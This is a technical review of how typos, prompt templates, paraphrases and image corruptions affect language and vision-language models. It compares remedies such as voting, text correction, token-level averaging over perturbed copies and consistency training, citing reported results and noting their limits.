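*Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (2024) found that typos severely reduced the performance of the models of the time. Losses in more recent tests are often smaller. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on altered French questions, and heavy keyboard typos did the most harm, lowering accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 points. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), typos and mixed noise lowered the score of a model that makes fixed-choice decisions by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average.

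The effect also depends on what makes a question hard. *LANTERN* (2026) found that more typos steadily lowered small models' accuracy on MMLU but had no clear effect on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It attributes this to the models' lack of specialist knowledge, which limits them on GPQA more than the spelling does.

Korean is more vulnerable to typos because its letters combine into syllable blocks. One wrong key can turn a block into a different valid syllable or break it into stray letters. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) added typos to between 5% and 25% of the syllables in 35,030 exam questions. Accuracy fell as typos increased, by up to 10 points for a 7.8-billion-parameter model. Removing spaces had almost no effect, even though it makes the text harder for people to read.

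Speech recognition tends to introduce a different kind of error, real words that the speaker didn't say. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that transcripts with few mistakes were nearly good enough for answering questions. When background noise had ruined the transcript, a stronger language model helped only a little. A model that processed the audio directly could answer some questions that a single wrong character in the transcript had made unanswerable.

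### Voting compared with correcting the text

If typos cause the errors, a program could remove the typos before the model answers. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) compared this with voting in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*. They tested Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large on three classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They perturbed only the instruction that describes the task, not the text to classify.

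Some of the damage consisted of letter edits, such as "clahsify" for "classify". The rest consisted of word substitutions, such as "Estimating the emotion" for "Evaluate the sentiment". They measured the share of accuracy lost:

$$\text{drop}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the damaged instruction}}{\text{accuracy with the original instruction}}$$

A language model is shown some examples of repaired text and asked to correct the damaged instruction. The repeated version runs the correction again until the text stops changing, up to five times. The voting version samples several rewritten instructions from the same correction prompt, classifies each text under all of them and takes the majority label.

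| Method | Drop with letter edits | Drop with word substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.7% | 17.4% |
| Voting over rewritten instructions | 3.7% | 13.0% |
| One correction | 1.6% | 13.0% |
| Repeated correction | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Repeated correction by a fine-tuned model | 3.0% | 7.2% |

Voting halved the loss from letter edits, but a single correction removed most of it. With word substitutions, the two methods did equally well. Correction also takes much less compute here, because the program can repair an instruction once and reuse it for thousands of texts, while voting needs several model calls for each text.

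Every instruction in the vote was already an attempted repair, so the experiment compares several sampled corrections with one. It doesn't test the usual form of voting over paraphrases or character noise. Both models are also small by current standards. Agrawal and colleagues searched for the edits that hurt performance most, so the damage was closer to an attack than to ordinary typing errors.

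Another of their methods replaced important words with alternatives that were more likely according to a language model. This increased the loss from letter edits from 7.7% to 11.0%, so trying to make text look more natural doesn't necessarily correct it.

A poor corrector can also do harm. Lee and Lee ran their misspelled Korean questions through KoGEC, a grammar corrector, before giving them to the model. Accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +0.5 points, depending on the model and type of typo. KoGEC fixed some stray letters, but it missed typos that formed valid syllables and sometimes rewrote a badly damaged question as a fluent one with a different meaning. For example, it turned a question about accounting information into one about information in general. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) concerns a related problem in speech recognition, where a corrector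 without access to the audio damages correct transcripts.

Warning the model about typos didn't reliably help either. On Korean mathematics problems with mistyped letters, the warning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 26.6% to 11.8%. Asking models to reason before answering raised accuracy on the exam questions for every type of typo, by 1.1 to 7.3 points. But it also raised accuracy on clean questions by 2.5 to 7.6 points, and only one of the four models gained more on misspelled questions than on clean ones. Lee and Lee did not test voting.

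Voting and correction both struggle when the damaged text no longer contains the information needed to answer. In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, Bao (2026) studied a system that transcribes spoken questions and then searches documents for the answer. For the accent with the most transcription errors, the overlap between the system's answers and the correct ones was 15% to 34% lower than with clean text. Misheard names were the main cause, and on one benchmark they accounted for 87% to 96% of the questions that the system answered correctly from clean text but not from the transcript.

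Bao tried two remedies. The first produced up to five transcripts of each recording, searched with every transcript and pooled the documents found. The second replaced misheard names with similar-sounding names from the document collection. Most of the loss remained with either remedy. Pooling documents differs from voting, but it has the same weakness as perturbing a noisy photograph. If the recognizer mishears a name in every transcript, combining the transcripts can't recover the name.

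### Changes of template

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested changes to punctuation, spacing, capital letters and option labels on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They measured the spread, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst templates. A method that reduces the spread makes the result depend less on an arbitrary choice of template, even if average accuracy stays the same.

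Averaging the class probabilities over several templates significantly reduced the spread for four of eight small open models, but it lowered accuracy. Seleznyov and colleagues traced this to individual templates that sometimes worked badly and pulled down the average. *Mind Your Format* (2024) had reported better results from averaging over five templates. For example, averaging raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on a film-review task from 87% to 94%. The choice of baseline may explain part of the difference, because Seleznyov and colleagues compare against the median accuracy over templates, which a few very bad templates barely affect.

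A majority vote is less sensitive to one bad template, and it works with models whose probabilities are unavailable. Seleznyov and colleagues tested it on ten of the tasks with two larger models.

| Model | Accuracy, one template | Accuracy, vote | Spread, one template | Spread, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 74.2% | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 62.5% | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |

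Voting reduced the spread in 19 of the 20 model-task combinations, but accuracy hardly changed. These larger models were much steadier than the small ones, whose spreads on the same tasks were 16 points or more. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues similarly found that higher average performance went with less variation across 132,000 prompt variations.

Batch calibration can be a better way than voting to reduce the effect of layout. It estimates how strongly a model favours each class across a group of inputs and subtracts that bias, without any extra model calls. It reduced the spread for six of the eight small models and raised accuracy for all of them. But it assumes that the classes are roughly equally common, and its results dropped the most when Seleznyov and colleagues made one class account for 90% of the examples.

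### Is prompt sensitivity partly an error of measurement?

Some of the apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers mark the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that rigid marking often rejects correct answers in an unexpected form. If the expected answer is "Paris" and the model writes "the French capital", an exact-match program will mark it wrong. A new prompt template that changes the form of the answers can therefore appear to change what the model gets right.

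One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. A common automatic scoring method compares the probabilities of the answer options. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a science exam ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when a second language model read each full answer and compared its meaning with the correct one. On mathematics problems, an automatic checker that recognized equivalent expressions gave similarly steady results.

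This objection could apply to some of the evidence on templates. Seleznyov and colleagues found that accuracy varied much more when generated answers had to match the expected text exactly, after some tidying, than when the options were ranked by probability. Hua and colleagues, by contrast, found large swings with probability ranking. It is unclear why the results differ, but Seleznyov and colleagues included two solved examples in each prompt, which may have shown the models which labels to use. In both studies, the marking method strongly affected how sensitive a model appeared.

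Language models used as judges can also be sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges a pair of equivalent prompts for choosing the better of two responses. One judge's majority verdict was the same under both prompts on only eight of ten questions, and the other's on seven. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found low agreement between verdicts under reworded instructions, even though people considered the instructions equivalent. *JudgeSense* (2026) adds that a judge can give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so a fair test has to separate that randomness from the effect of wording.

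This reply does little to weaken the objection. Comparing an answer with a known solution is usually easier than deciding which of two responses is better. Human markers also agreed closely with the judge Hua and colleagues used.

A stronger reply comes from the same human markers, who checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong on only 73% of the questions, and on only 52% for GPQA Diamond, a hard science exam. On the rest, whether the model was right depended on the template. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling doesn't explain the differences.

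A model's average accuracy can stay the same across wordings even when its individual answers change. If it gets questions 1 to 80 out of 100 right with one wording and questions 21 to 100 right with another, it scores 80% both times, but 40 questions switch between right and wrong. Voting depends on variation in individual answers, so it can still help when average accuracy barely changes. Hua and colleagues are persuasive about the largest reported swings in accuracy, but their results don't rule out the modest gains from paraphrasing.

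Kozodoi and colleagues reply that they extract answers the same way for every method and measure disagreement between a model's own answers. Rigid marking is therefore unlikely to explain why paraphrasing outperforms self-consistency. It could explain this only if rewording a question also made the model more likely to put its answer in the required form, and their paraphrasing prompt leaves the formatting instructions unchanged.

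## How does it work in models that read both images and text?

A vision-language model writes its answer as free text, which makes it hard to combine answers from several perturbed copies of an input. Given two copies of a street photograph, it might write "a red truck" for one and "the red bus" for the other. A vote between these answers would be tied, and would ignore that both contain "red". *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2025) avoids this problem by combining the predictions for each token as the model writes.

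### Token-level aggregation

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors called visual tokens, which a language model processes together with the question. Test-time augmentation can average the language model's next-token probabilities over perturbed copies of the input, much as it averages an image classifier's class probabilities.

Let Iᵢ and tᵢ be the image and text in copy i, and let y_{<j} be the part of the answer written before step j. For each possible next token v, the program averages the probabilities from all N copies and then picks the token with the highest average:

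$$\bar p_j(v)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p(v\mid I_i,t_i,y_{<j}),\qquad y_j=\arg\max_v \bar p_j(v)$$

It adds this token to the answer and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Every copy continues from the same text, even if a different token ranked first for that copy. The table shows how this could work for the street photograph, with the two most likely tokens at each step.

| Answer so far | Next token | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Average |
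|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | a | 0.6 | 0.4 | **0.50** |
| | the | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| a | red | 0.7 | 0.8 | **0.75** |
| | large | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| a red | truck | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| | bus | 0.4 | 0.7 | **0.55** |

The result is "a red bus", which neither copy would have produced alone. Copy 1 would have produced "a red truck", and copy 2's output would have started with "the".

Woo, Jang and colleagues' *RITUAL* (2024) had already combined next-token probabilities from an image and a randomly transformed version of it, to stop models from describing things that aren't in the image. Kaya and colleagues use more copies and also perturb the question. In one of their examples, a model gave the total on a receipt as 100.00, the cash the customer had handed over. Combining the predictions from several copies gave the correct total, 71.10.

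They argue that correcting each token keeps an early mistake from spoiling the rest of the answer. They prove that this beats choosing among finished answers if it raises the chance of a correct token by a fixed proportion at every step and the answer is long enough. Suppose a model gets each token right 95% of the time, and combining its predictions across copies of the input raises this to 97%. A nine-token answer is then completely right 76% of the time. Generating eight separate answers and choosing one would give a right answer 80% of the time, assuming the chooser succeeds in 80% of the cases where at least one answer is right. At 100 tokens, combining does better, with 4.8% of answers right compared with 3.7% for choosing. Answers in the experiments averaged about nine tokens, so the proof does little to explain the results.

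### Results on nine benchmarks

The main experiments used SmolVLM2-2.2B, a small model with 2.2 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples from each of nine benchmarks. Token-level averaging used eight copies, and self-consistency used eight sampled answers to the original input.

| Benchmark | Single run | Self-consistency | Token-level averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | 74.2 | 74.4 | 75.6 |
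| OCRBench (reading text) | 72.9 | 72.6 | 73.4 |
| OCRVQA (book covers) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.8 |
| GQA (everyday scenes) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 73.2 | 72.6 | 72.8 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 68.5 | 3.1 | 68.8 |
| MME-RealWorld (detailed scenes) | 27.8 | 26.2 | 31.1 |
| AMBER (yes/no questions) | 68.7 | 70.4 | 75.4 |
| COCO (captions) | 9.1 | 8.2 | 15.9 |
| Mean | 43.8 | 36.4 | 47.9 |

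The rise in the mean overstates the improvement, because nearly half of it comes from OCRVQA and GQA, where the single run scored zero. The model answers 73% of questions about text in photographs, so it should be able to read at least one book cover in 1,000. Both benchmarks require an exact match with the expected answer, so the zeros probably reflect how the model phrased its answers. Hua and colleagues described the same marking problem for text. Phrasing also affects the caption score, which measures overlap with the wording of human captions.

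The average on the other six benchmarks rose from 64.2 to 66.2, mostly because of gains on AMBER and MME-RealWorld. The drop on TextVQA is well within the standard error of 1.3 points.

Self-consistency's low mean is also misleading, because it comes almost entirely from AI2D. Its score there was 3.1, far below random guessing on multiple-choice questions. When the model instead picked one of eight answers sampled in the same way, it scored 69.2. The samples therefore usually included the right answer, and the voting program probably failed to extract or count the answers properly. Without AI2D, self-consistency and the single run have nearly the same mean (40.6 and 40.7).

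Token-level averaging took 2.99 seconds per question, compared with 1.43 for a single run and 3.73 for self-consistency. With 16 copies, it took 4.77 seconds, and peak memory rose from 4.6 to 8.75 gigabytes. Running the copies one after another avoids most of the extra memory use but takes longer.

### Where the gain comes from

Changing the question produced almost all of the gain. Kaya and colleagues altered the question with typing errors, split or deleted words and swapped sentences, then added "In other words" and the original question. Their image perturbations included rotation, blur, colour changes and blanked-out patches. The next table gives the mean over the nine benchmarks with 16 copies.

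| What changed | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (single run) | 43.8 |
| Image only | 43.5 |
| Question only | 48.2 |
| Image and question | 48.3 |
| Image and question, with the question paraphrased by the model | 48.5 |
| Image and question, without the original question at the end | 45.1 |

They conclude that changing both the image and the question consistently works better than changing either alone, but changing only the question did better than changing both on four of the nine benchmarks. Kozodoi and colleagues, who voted over finished answers, found that changing both did worse than a single call to the model.

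The small lead for paraphrasing comes from captions, where the score rose from 9.1 to 46.2. Paraphrasing still scored zero on OCRVQA and GQA. Removing the original question from the end of the prompt lowered seven scores but raised GQA from 5.5 to 31.2, another sign that wording strongly affects the exact-match results. Repeating the original question also repeats any typos in it in every copy.

The choice of aggregation rule mattered less. With eight copies, averaging token probabilities scored 47.9, taking a majority vote on each token scored 46.6, and choosing the single most confident token scored 45.6. Asking the model to merge the finished answers scored 46.8. The mean score was highest with 16 copies, and scores on charts and captions fell with more.

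Kaya and colleagues then applied the 16-copy settings, without retuning, to other models. The last column below leaves out OCRVQA, GQA and COCO, the three benchmarks where phrasing probably matters most.

| Model | Single run | 16 copies | Change on the other six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-256M | 31.8 | 35.0 | +1.8 |
| SmolVLM2-500M | 36.7 | 37.3 | −0.5 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 43.8 | 48.3 | +2.4 |
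| Ovis2-1B | 62.6 | 62.8 | −1.7 |
| Ovis2-2B | 65.2 | 67.2 | +0.3 |
| Ovis2-4B | 68.3 | 69.1 | −0.6 |
| Ovis2-9B | 70.3 | 71.0 | +0.5 |
| InternVL2-1B | 52.1 | 52.7 | 0.0 |

The mean rose for every model, but SmolVLM2-2.2B, the model used to choose the settings, had the clearest gain on the other six benchmarks. The smallest model's gain came from AMBER, where its score rose from 29.5 to 53.3, about what guessing yes or no would give. Its scores fell on four of the other five. Ovis2-1B gained 24 points on GQA but scored lower on six of the remaining eight benchmarks. For most of these models, the method may correct the form of answers more than their content.

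### Training a model to agree with itself

The combined answer can also serve as a training target. Kaya and colleagues tried this form of test-time adaptation, resetting the model's weights before each new question. The mean score rose from 48.3 to 50.3, mainly because of gains on captions and GQA, while five of the other seven scores fell.

Chou, Chandhok and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Consistency in Vision Language Models*, update the model specifically to make its answers agree. They start with K versions of one input, such as rewordings of the question or restyled versions of the picture. The program groups similar answers and takes the most common answer in the largest group, ŷ, as a provisional label. It then lowers the loss

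$$L=\alpha\,\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big[\mathrm{CE}(p_i,p_j)+\mathrm{CE}(p_j,p_i)\big]+\beta\,\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{CE}(\hat y,p_k)$$

CE is cross-entropy, which is large when two predictions differ. In the first sum, pᵢ summarizes the model's token predictions over its whole answer to version i, so this term penalizes differences between versions. In the second sum, p_k is the token-by-token predictions, and this term moves the predictions for every version towards the provisional label. In tests of different weights, α = 0.5 and β = 1 worked best. The program usually takes one to four training steps and keeps the step at which the answers are most alike.

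The table gives results for Qwen2-VL, a model with seven billion parameters. Consistency is how often answers to different versions of an input have similar meanings.

| Versions of the input | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded question | 66.7% | 72.1% | 65.8% | 93.6% |
| Restyled image | 21.1% | 22.6% | 61.7% | 99.1% |
| Partly covered image | 29.1% | 30.4% | 34.6% | 99.5% |

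On restyled images, the model became almost perfectly consistent while still getting more than three-quarters of its answers wrong. Neither term in the loss uses the correct answer, so the model can satisfy both by repeating the same mistake. One example used four restyled versions of a picture of a television studio. Before the update, only one of the model's descriptions was close to correct, a studio with a camera and lights. Afterwards, the model called all four a living room.

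Rewording gave better results, probably because the most common answer was already right more often. Accuracy on the benchmark's rewordings rose to 71.9% even when Chou and colleagues trained on separately generated ones. With separately restyled images, accuracy barely changed (21.4%), although consistency reached 96.0%.

### Corrupted images

There is almost no direct evidence on whether combining predictions over perturbed copies helps these models with corrupted images. Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, knew of no earlier work that adapted general-purpose models of this kind to corrupted images at test time. They note that the token-level method has not been evaluated on common corruptions, and they tested a different remedy in their own experiments.

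Three models with two to four billion parameters answered 765 multiple-choice questions about real-world scenes. When the images were altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, average accuracy fell by 8.1 to 12.3 percentage points. One remedy shifts and rescales the model's internal signals on corrupted images so that their average and spread match those on clean images. This raised accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.6 points. Accuracy improved most on low-contrast images, by 5.7 points on average, but got worse on JPEG-compressed images.

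The same kind of correction works much better for a classifier that averages all the visual tokens into one vector. The accuracy of a simple scene classifier fell from 94.5% to 57.6% on corrupted images, and the correction raised it to 84.0%. Corruption changes each visual token differently, but averaging cancels many of these differences and leaves a shift shared across images. A language model reads the tokens separately, so removing the shared shift leaves most of the damage. This may be why subtracting an average embedding helped CLIP, which also represents an image as a single vector.

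The corrections in these experiments didn't depend on the particular image, so the results don't rule out a benefit from combining predictions on perturbed copies, which do. But each copy would still contain the corruption, and changing only the image didn't improve SmolVLM2-2.2B's performance even on ordinary benchmarks.

It is also unclear how much corruption harms these models' accuracy. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes vision-language models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contains similar damage. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), blur lowered SmolVLM2-500M's accuracy to 97% on 100 images that the model had already classified correctly. Saxena and colleagues found a much larger effect from enlarging and resampling images, which lowered accuracy on MMBench by up to 34 points. At the strongest setting, this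 removed about two-thirds of the accuracy that models gained from seeing the picture.

Small, harmless changes to an image often alter a model's individual answers, so averaging has different predictions to combine. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that a small Qwen model gave a different answer after at least one such change for 37.6% of images. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) found that shifts of a few pixels could also change the answers of two much larger models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

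The usual image perturbations may not suit these models. On MMBench, Saxena and colleagues found that mirroring the image lowered accuracy by an average of 6.9 points, while automatically adjusting its contrast had no effect. Mirroring reverses any writing in the image and can change the right answer to a question about left and right.

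## When does it make answers worse, and does disagreement give warning?

Test-time augmentation lowers accuracy when the perturbed copies are harder to answer than the original input, or when they no longer have the same answer. Turning a picture of a 6 upside down makes it a 9. A paraphrase of a question about treating Lyme disease in a pregnant woman might leave out the pregnancy, which rules out some antibiotics. A small change in wording can turn "Who did Arsenal beat?" into "Who beat Arsenal?", which is a different question.

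A model may also make errors on perturbed copies that are unlike its training data, so *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) advises against perturbations that produce data outside the target distribution. If the model makes the same mistake on every copy, the agreement among its predictions can make the wrong answer look trustworthy.

### Large losses on small medical images

In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Daniel Nobrega Medeiros reports severe losses in accuracy. He trained four models on each of three sets of 28-by-28-pixel medical images: bowel tissue (PathMNIST), skin lesions (DermaMNIST) and blood cells (BloodMNIST). The perturbations combined flips, crops, rotations of up to 15 degrees, blur and colour changes. The table gives accuracy on the original image, then accuracy with predictions averaged over 50 copies.

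| Model | PathMNIST | DermaMNIST | BloodMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51.3% → 46.0% | 67.3% → 66.9% | 74.7% → 67.1% |
| Two-layer network | 50.4% → 49.9% | 68.4% → 68.4% | 79.5% → 70.7% |
| Small convolutional network | 88.1% → 59.6% | 75.7% → 73.2% | 94.5% → 79.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0% → 55.4% | 74.2% → 75.8% | 95.7% → 85.7% |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 pairings, although three of the losses were under one percentage point (one is too small to show in the table). The only gain was 1.6 points, for ResNet-18 on skin lesions.

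In the paper's detailed results for PathMNIST, averaging 50 perturbed copies did less harm than using one, contrary to the abstract's statement that the harm grows with the number of copies. ResNet-18 lost about 43 points when a single perturbed copy replaced the original and 31.6 points with 50 copies. The small convolutional network lost 37.0 points with one copy and 28.6 with 50. Most of the harm therefore comes from perturbing the image at all, and averaging repairs some of it but leaves the systematic errors.

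Medeiros attributes these errors mainly to batch normalization. The networks use means and variances computed from unaltered training images, which may not suit rotated or blurred copies. One of the two remedies he tested was adding the original image to the average. This helped a great deal when there was only one perturbed copy, cutting ResNet-18's loss on BloodMNIST from 21.1 points to 2.6. With ten or more copies, the original had little weight in the average and most of the benefit disappeared.

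The second remedy, a more direct test of the explanation, kept the original image in the average and also re-estimated the means and variances from the perturbed images. On BloodMNIST with ten copies, ResNet-18 then lost 1.3 points, compared with 7.2 when only the original was added and 9.2 with neither remedy. On PathMNIST, however, re-estimation lowered accuracy.

Batch normalization also can't explain the losses of models that don't use it. On BloodMNIST, logistic regression lost 7.7 points and the two-layer network 8.8, not much less than ResNet-18's 10.0. A broader explanation is that none of the models had learned to recognize altered images. The small images make this worse, because rotating a 28-pixel picture by 15 degrees changes many of its pixel values. Changing only colour and sharpness did less harm than changing the geometry, but ResNet-18 still lost more than five points on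 BloodMNIST.

### Better results with larger images and pretrained models

PathMNIST is a reduced-size version of a tissue collection called NCT-CRC-HE-100K, which Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, tested at full size. Their ResNet-18 started at 86.9%, almost the same accuracy as the one in the table, but averaging raised it by 1.1 points. (They averaged the accuracies of the classes, so that rare classes counted equally.)

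Several differences could account for the opposite result. Chen and colleagues' network had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, and they trained only a final layer on tissue. They also used gentler perturbations, the eight combinations of quarter turns and mirror images, including the original. These move pixels without blending them. Tissue on a slide has no natural top or bottom, so the copies look as typical as the originals. Batch normalization alone doesn't make averaging fail, since this ResNet-18 uses it too.

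In tests of 15 pretrained models on four tissue datasets, averaging improved results for 50 of the 60 model-dataset pairs and corrected 1.6 predictions for every one it made wrong. The average gain was 1.28 points for the six general-purpose models but only 0.30 for the nine pretrained on tissue images. Chen and colleagues advise skipping the method by default for the specialized models, because such a small gain rarely justifies eight times the computation.

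They also found an error that the copies share. Laboratories stain tissue before photographing it, and the colours vary. Without software to standardize the colours, the specialized models' accuracy fell by about seven points, and averaging recovered only 0.3 points. Rotating an image doesn't change its stain, so all eight copies have the same unfamiliar colours.

### What the extra copies cost

Running all K copies in parallel can shorten the wait if the hardware has spare capacity, but it doesn't reduce the total computation. For the small vision-language model in the previous section, eight copies took only about twice as long as one run. On a laptop graphics processor, Kalita and Singh found that seven runs took between 7.9 and 15.2 times as long as one, probably in part because creating the copies takes time.

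One way to save computation, mentioned earlier, is to skip perturbations with a learned weight of zero, which left Shanmugam and colleagues only 20 of 128 copies to make for pictures of flowers. Another is to make copies only when the model is unsure. If a program uses K copies for a share q of inputs and a single run for the rest, the average number of runs per input is

$$1+q(K-1)$$

Chen and colleagues apply this rule using the entropy of the first prediction. On their hardest dataset, averaging all eight copies of every image improved the specialized models by 0.50 points. Using copies for 21% of images kept 0.43 points of that gain and needed about 2.5 runs per image instead of 8. Using them for 46% kept the whole gain and needed about 4.2 runs per image.

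*Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) uses the same kind of rule for text classifiers, where saving computation matters more because a language model has to write each copy. *Adaptive Test-Time Augmentation for Low-Power CPU* (2021) instead adds copies one at a time and stops once the average prediction is confident enough, so only difficult images use the full set.

All these rules skip mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. That does little harm on clean images, because mild perturbations seldom change a confident answer. But pixel noise can make a classifier both wrong and confident, so a threshold chosen on clean images might skip the noisy images where augmentation is most needed.

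Entropy also doesn't show whether averaging will change an answer for the better. Among the answers that averaging changed, no signal from the first prediction separated corrections from new errors with an AUROC above about 0.56. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of another, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Disagreement between copies of an image

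If slightly blurring an image changes the model's prediction, that prediction seems less trustworthy. Low confidence on the original image is also a warning sign, and measuring it takes only one run of the model. Kalita and Singh tested whether disagreement between predictions adds any information beyond that confidence.

They made six copies of each image using mild perturbations: a two-degree rotation, faint noise, light blur, JPEG compression, and small increases in brightness and contrast. Let S be the share of copies with the same answer as the original, and D the average change in the model's top probability. Their consistency score is

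$$C=\tfrac12 S+\tfrac12(1-D)$$

The table shows each score's AUROC for separating right predictions from wrong ones on clean images. The score in the last column is the model's confidence averaged over a different set of copies, made with flips and two-pixel shifts.

| Models | Confidence on the original | Consistency score C | Agreement S alone | Average confidence over copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
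| Pretrained convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 | – |
| Pretrained vision transformers | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 | – |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.939 |
| Mixed group of 13 models | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 | 0.865 |

Consistency was a worse warning than ordinary confidence in every group, and agreement alone was much worse. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, where a second signal would be most useful, agreement had an AUROC of 0.508. Confidence averaged over the copies was a better warning than agreement, and in one group it was also better than confidence on the original input.

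The inequality given earlier explains this. A perturbation can change an answer only if the gap γ between the two highest logits is at most √2‖Δ‖, where Δ is the vector of changes to the logits. The original prediction already gives γ, so disagreement can add information only if perturbations change the logits differently for right and wrong predictions that started with the same logits.

Kalita and Singh tested a simpler version of this condition by sorting images into ten groups by γ. Within the groups, the size of the change separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in tissue images, where an image's distance from the decision boundary predicted very well whether averaging would change the model's answer (0.947), but the similarity of its copies' embeddings barely predicted it (0.568).

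Kalita and Singh also use the inequality to identify stable predictions without making copies of each new image. They first take a set of unlabelled calibration images and compute, for each one, the largest change over the six perturbations:

$$R=\sqrt2\,\max_k\lVert\Delta_k\rVert$$

They set a threshold at roughly the 95th percentile of R, and a new image passes if its gap γ is above that threshold. If new images come from the same source as the calibration images, the chance that an image passes and the model's answer then changes under any of the six perturbations is at most 5%. This guarantee covers only stability under these mild perturbations. About 23% of images passed, and the model was right on 98.9% of them, compared with 82.6% of the rest. When the threshold was set on clean images, almost no corrupted images passed.

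### Noise as an exception

Disagreement was more useful on noisy images. The consistency score's AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than that of the gap γ on the four noise corruptions in the extended version of CIFAR-10-C, but about 0.04 lower on blurred images. Noise had made the networks badly overconfident, with average confidence 38 percentage points above accuracy.

Blurring was the most informative perturbation here. It removes some of the noise, so if the answer changes, the noise was probably responsible for the original answer. A score based on the blurred copy alone reached 0.878, compared with 0.753 for γ. Similar checks can reveal some deliberately altered images (see the next section).

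Using consistency in practice requires knowing what kind of corruption to expect. Kalita and Singh trained a simple model to combine consistency with confidence. When the training data included labelled examples of the same corruption, consistency raised the AUROC on noisy images by 0.13. The gain was 0.067 with examples of other kinds of noise, and 0.002 with examples of only blur, weather and digital corruptions.

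### Calibration

A score can rank right answers above wrong ones and still give misleading probabilities. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error measures how far a model departs from this. It groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

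Averaging predictions over perturbed copies usually lowers confidence, which helps only if the model was overconfident. On Chen and colleagues' hardest dataset, averaging lowered the calibration error of the overconfident tissue models from 0.058 to 0.049 but raised that of the general-purpose models from 0.011 to 0.036. Medeiros found larger changes in both directions. The error fell from 0.196 to 0.039 for ResNet-18 on skin lesions, the only pairing of model and dataset in which accuracy rose, and increased from 0.011 to 0.136 for the small convolutional network on blood cells. Correcting the probabilities directly, for example with a temperature, takes less compute.

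### Disagreement between paraphrases

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks and found that, in some cases, more than 23% of questions received both right and wrong answers when paraphrased. The models often got at least one paraphrase right.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested whether this variation helps to identify wrong answers. They turned each answer into an embedding and measured the spread of the embeddings by their total variance U. This has two parts:

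$$U_{\text{total}}=U_{\text{within}}+U_{\text{between}}$$

The first part is the average variance among repeated answers to one wording, and the second is the variance between the average answers to different wordings. The table compares two ways of using 12 answers per question, on 1,000 questions from each of two factual benchmarks. The figures are AUROC for separating right from wrong answers.

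| Model and benchmark | One wording, 12 answers | Six wordings, two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 Chat, TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 Chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 Base, TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 Base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |

Paraphrasing gave a better warning for GPT-3.5 and the chat version of Llama 2, but made almost no difference for the base version, which wasn't trained as a chat assistant. In a separate test on GPT-3.5, paraphrasing improved the warning without lowering accuracy, while raising the sampling temperature improved it but lowered accuracy. Cox and colleagues describe the improvement as better calibration, but AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, so their results don't show whether answers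 with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time.

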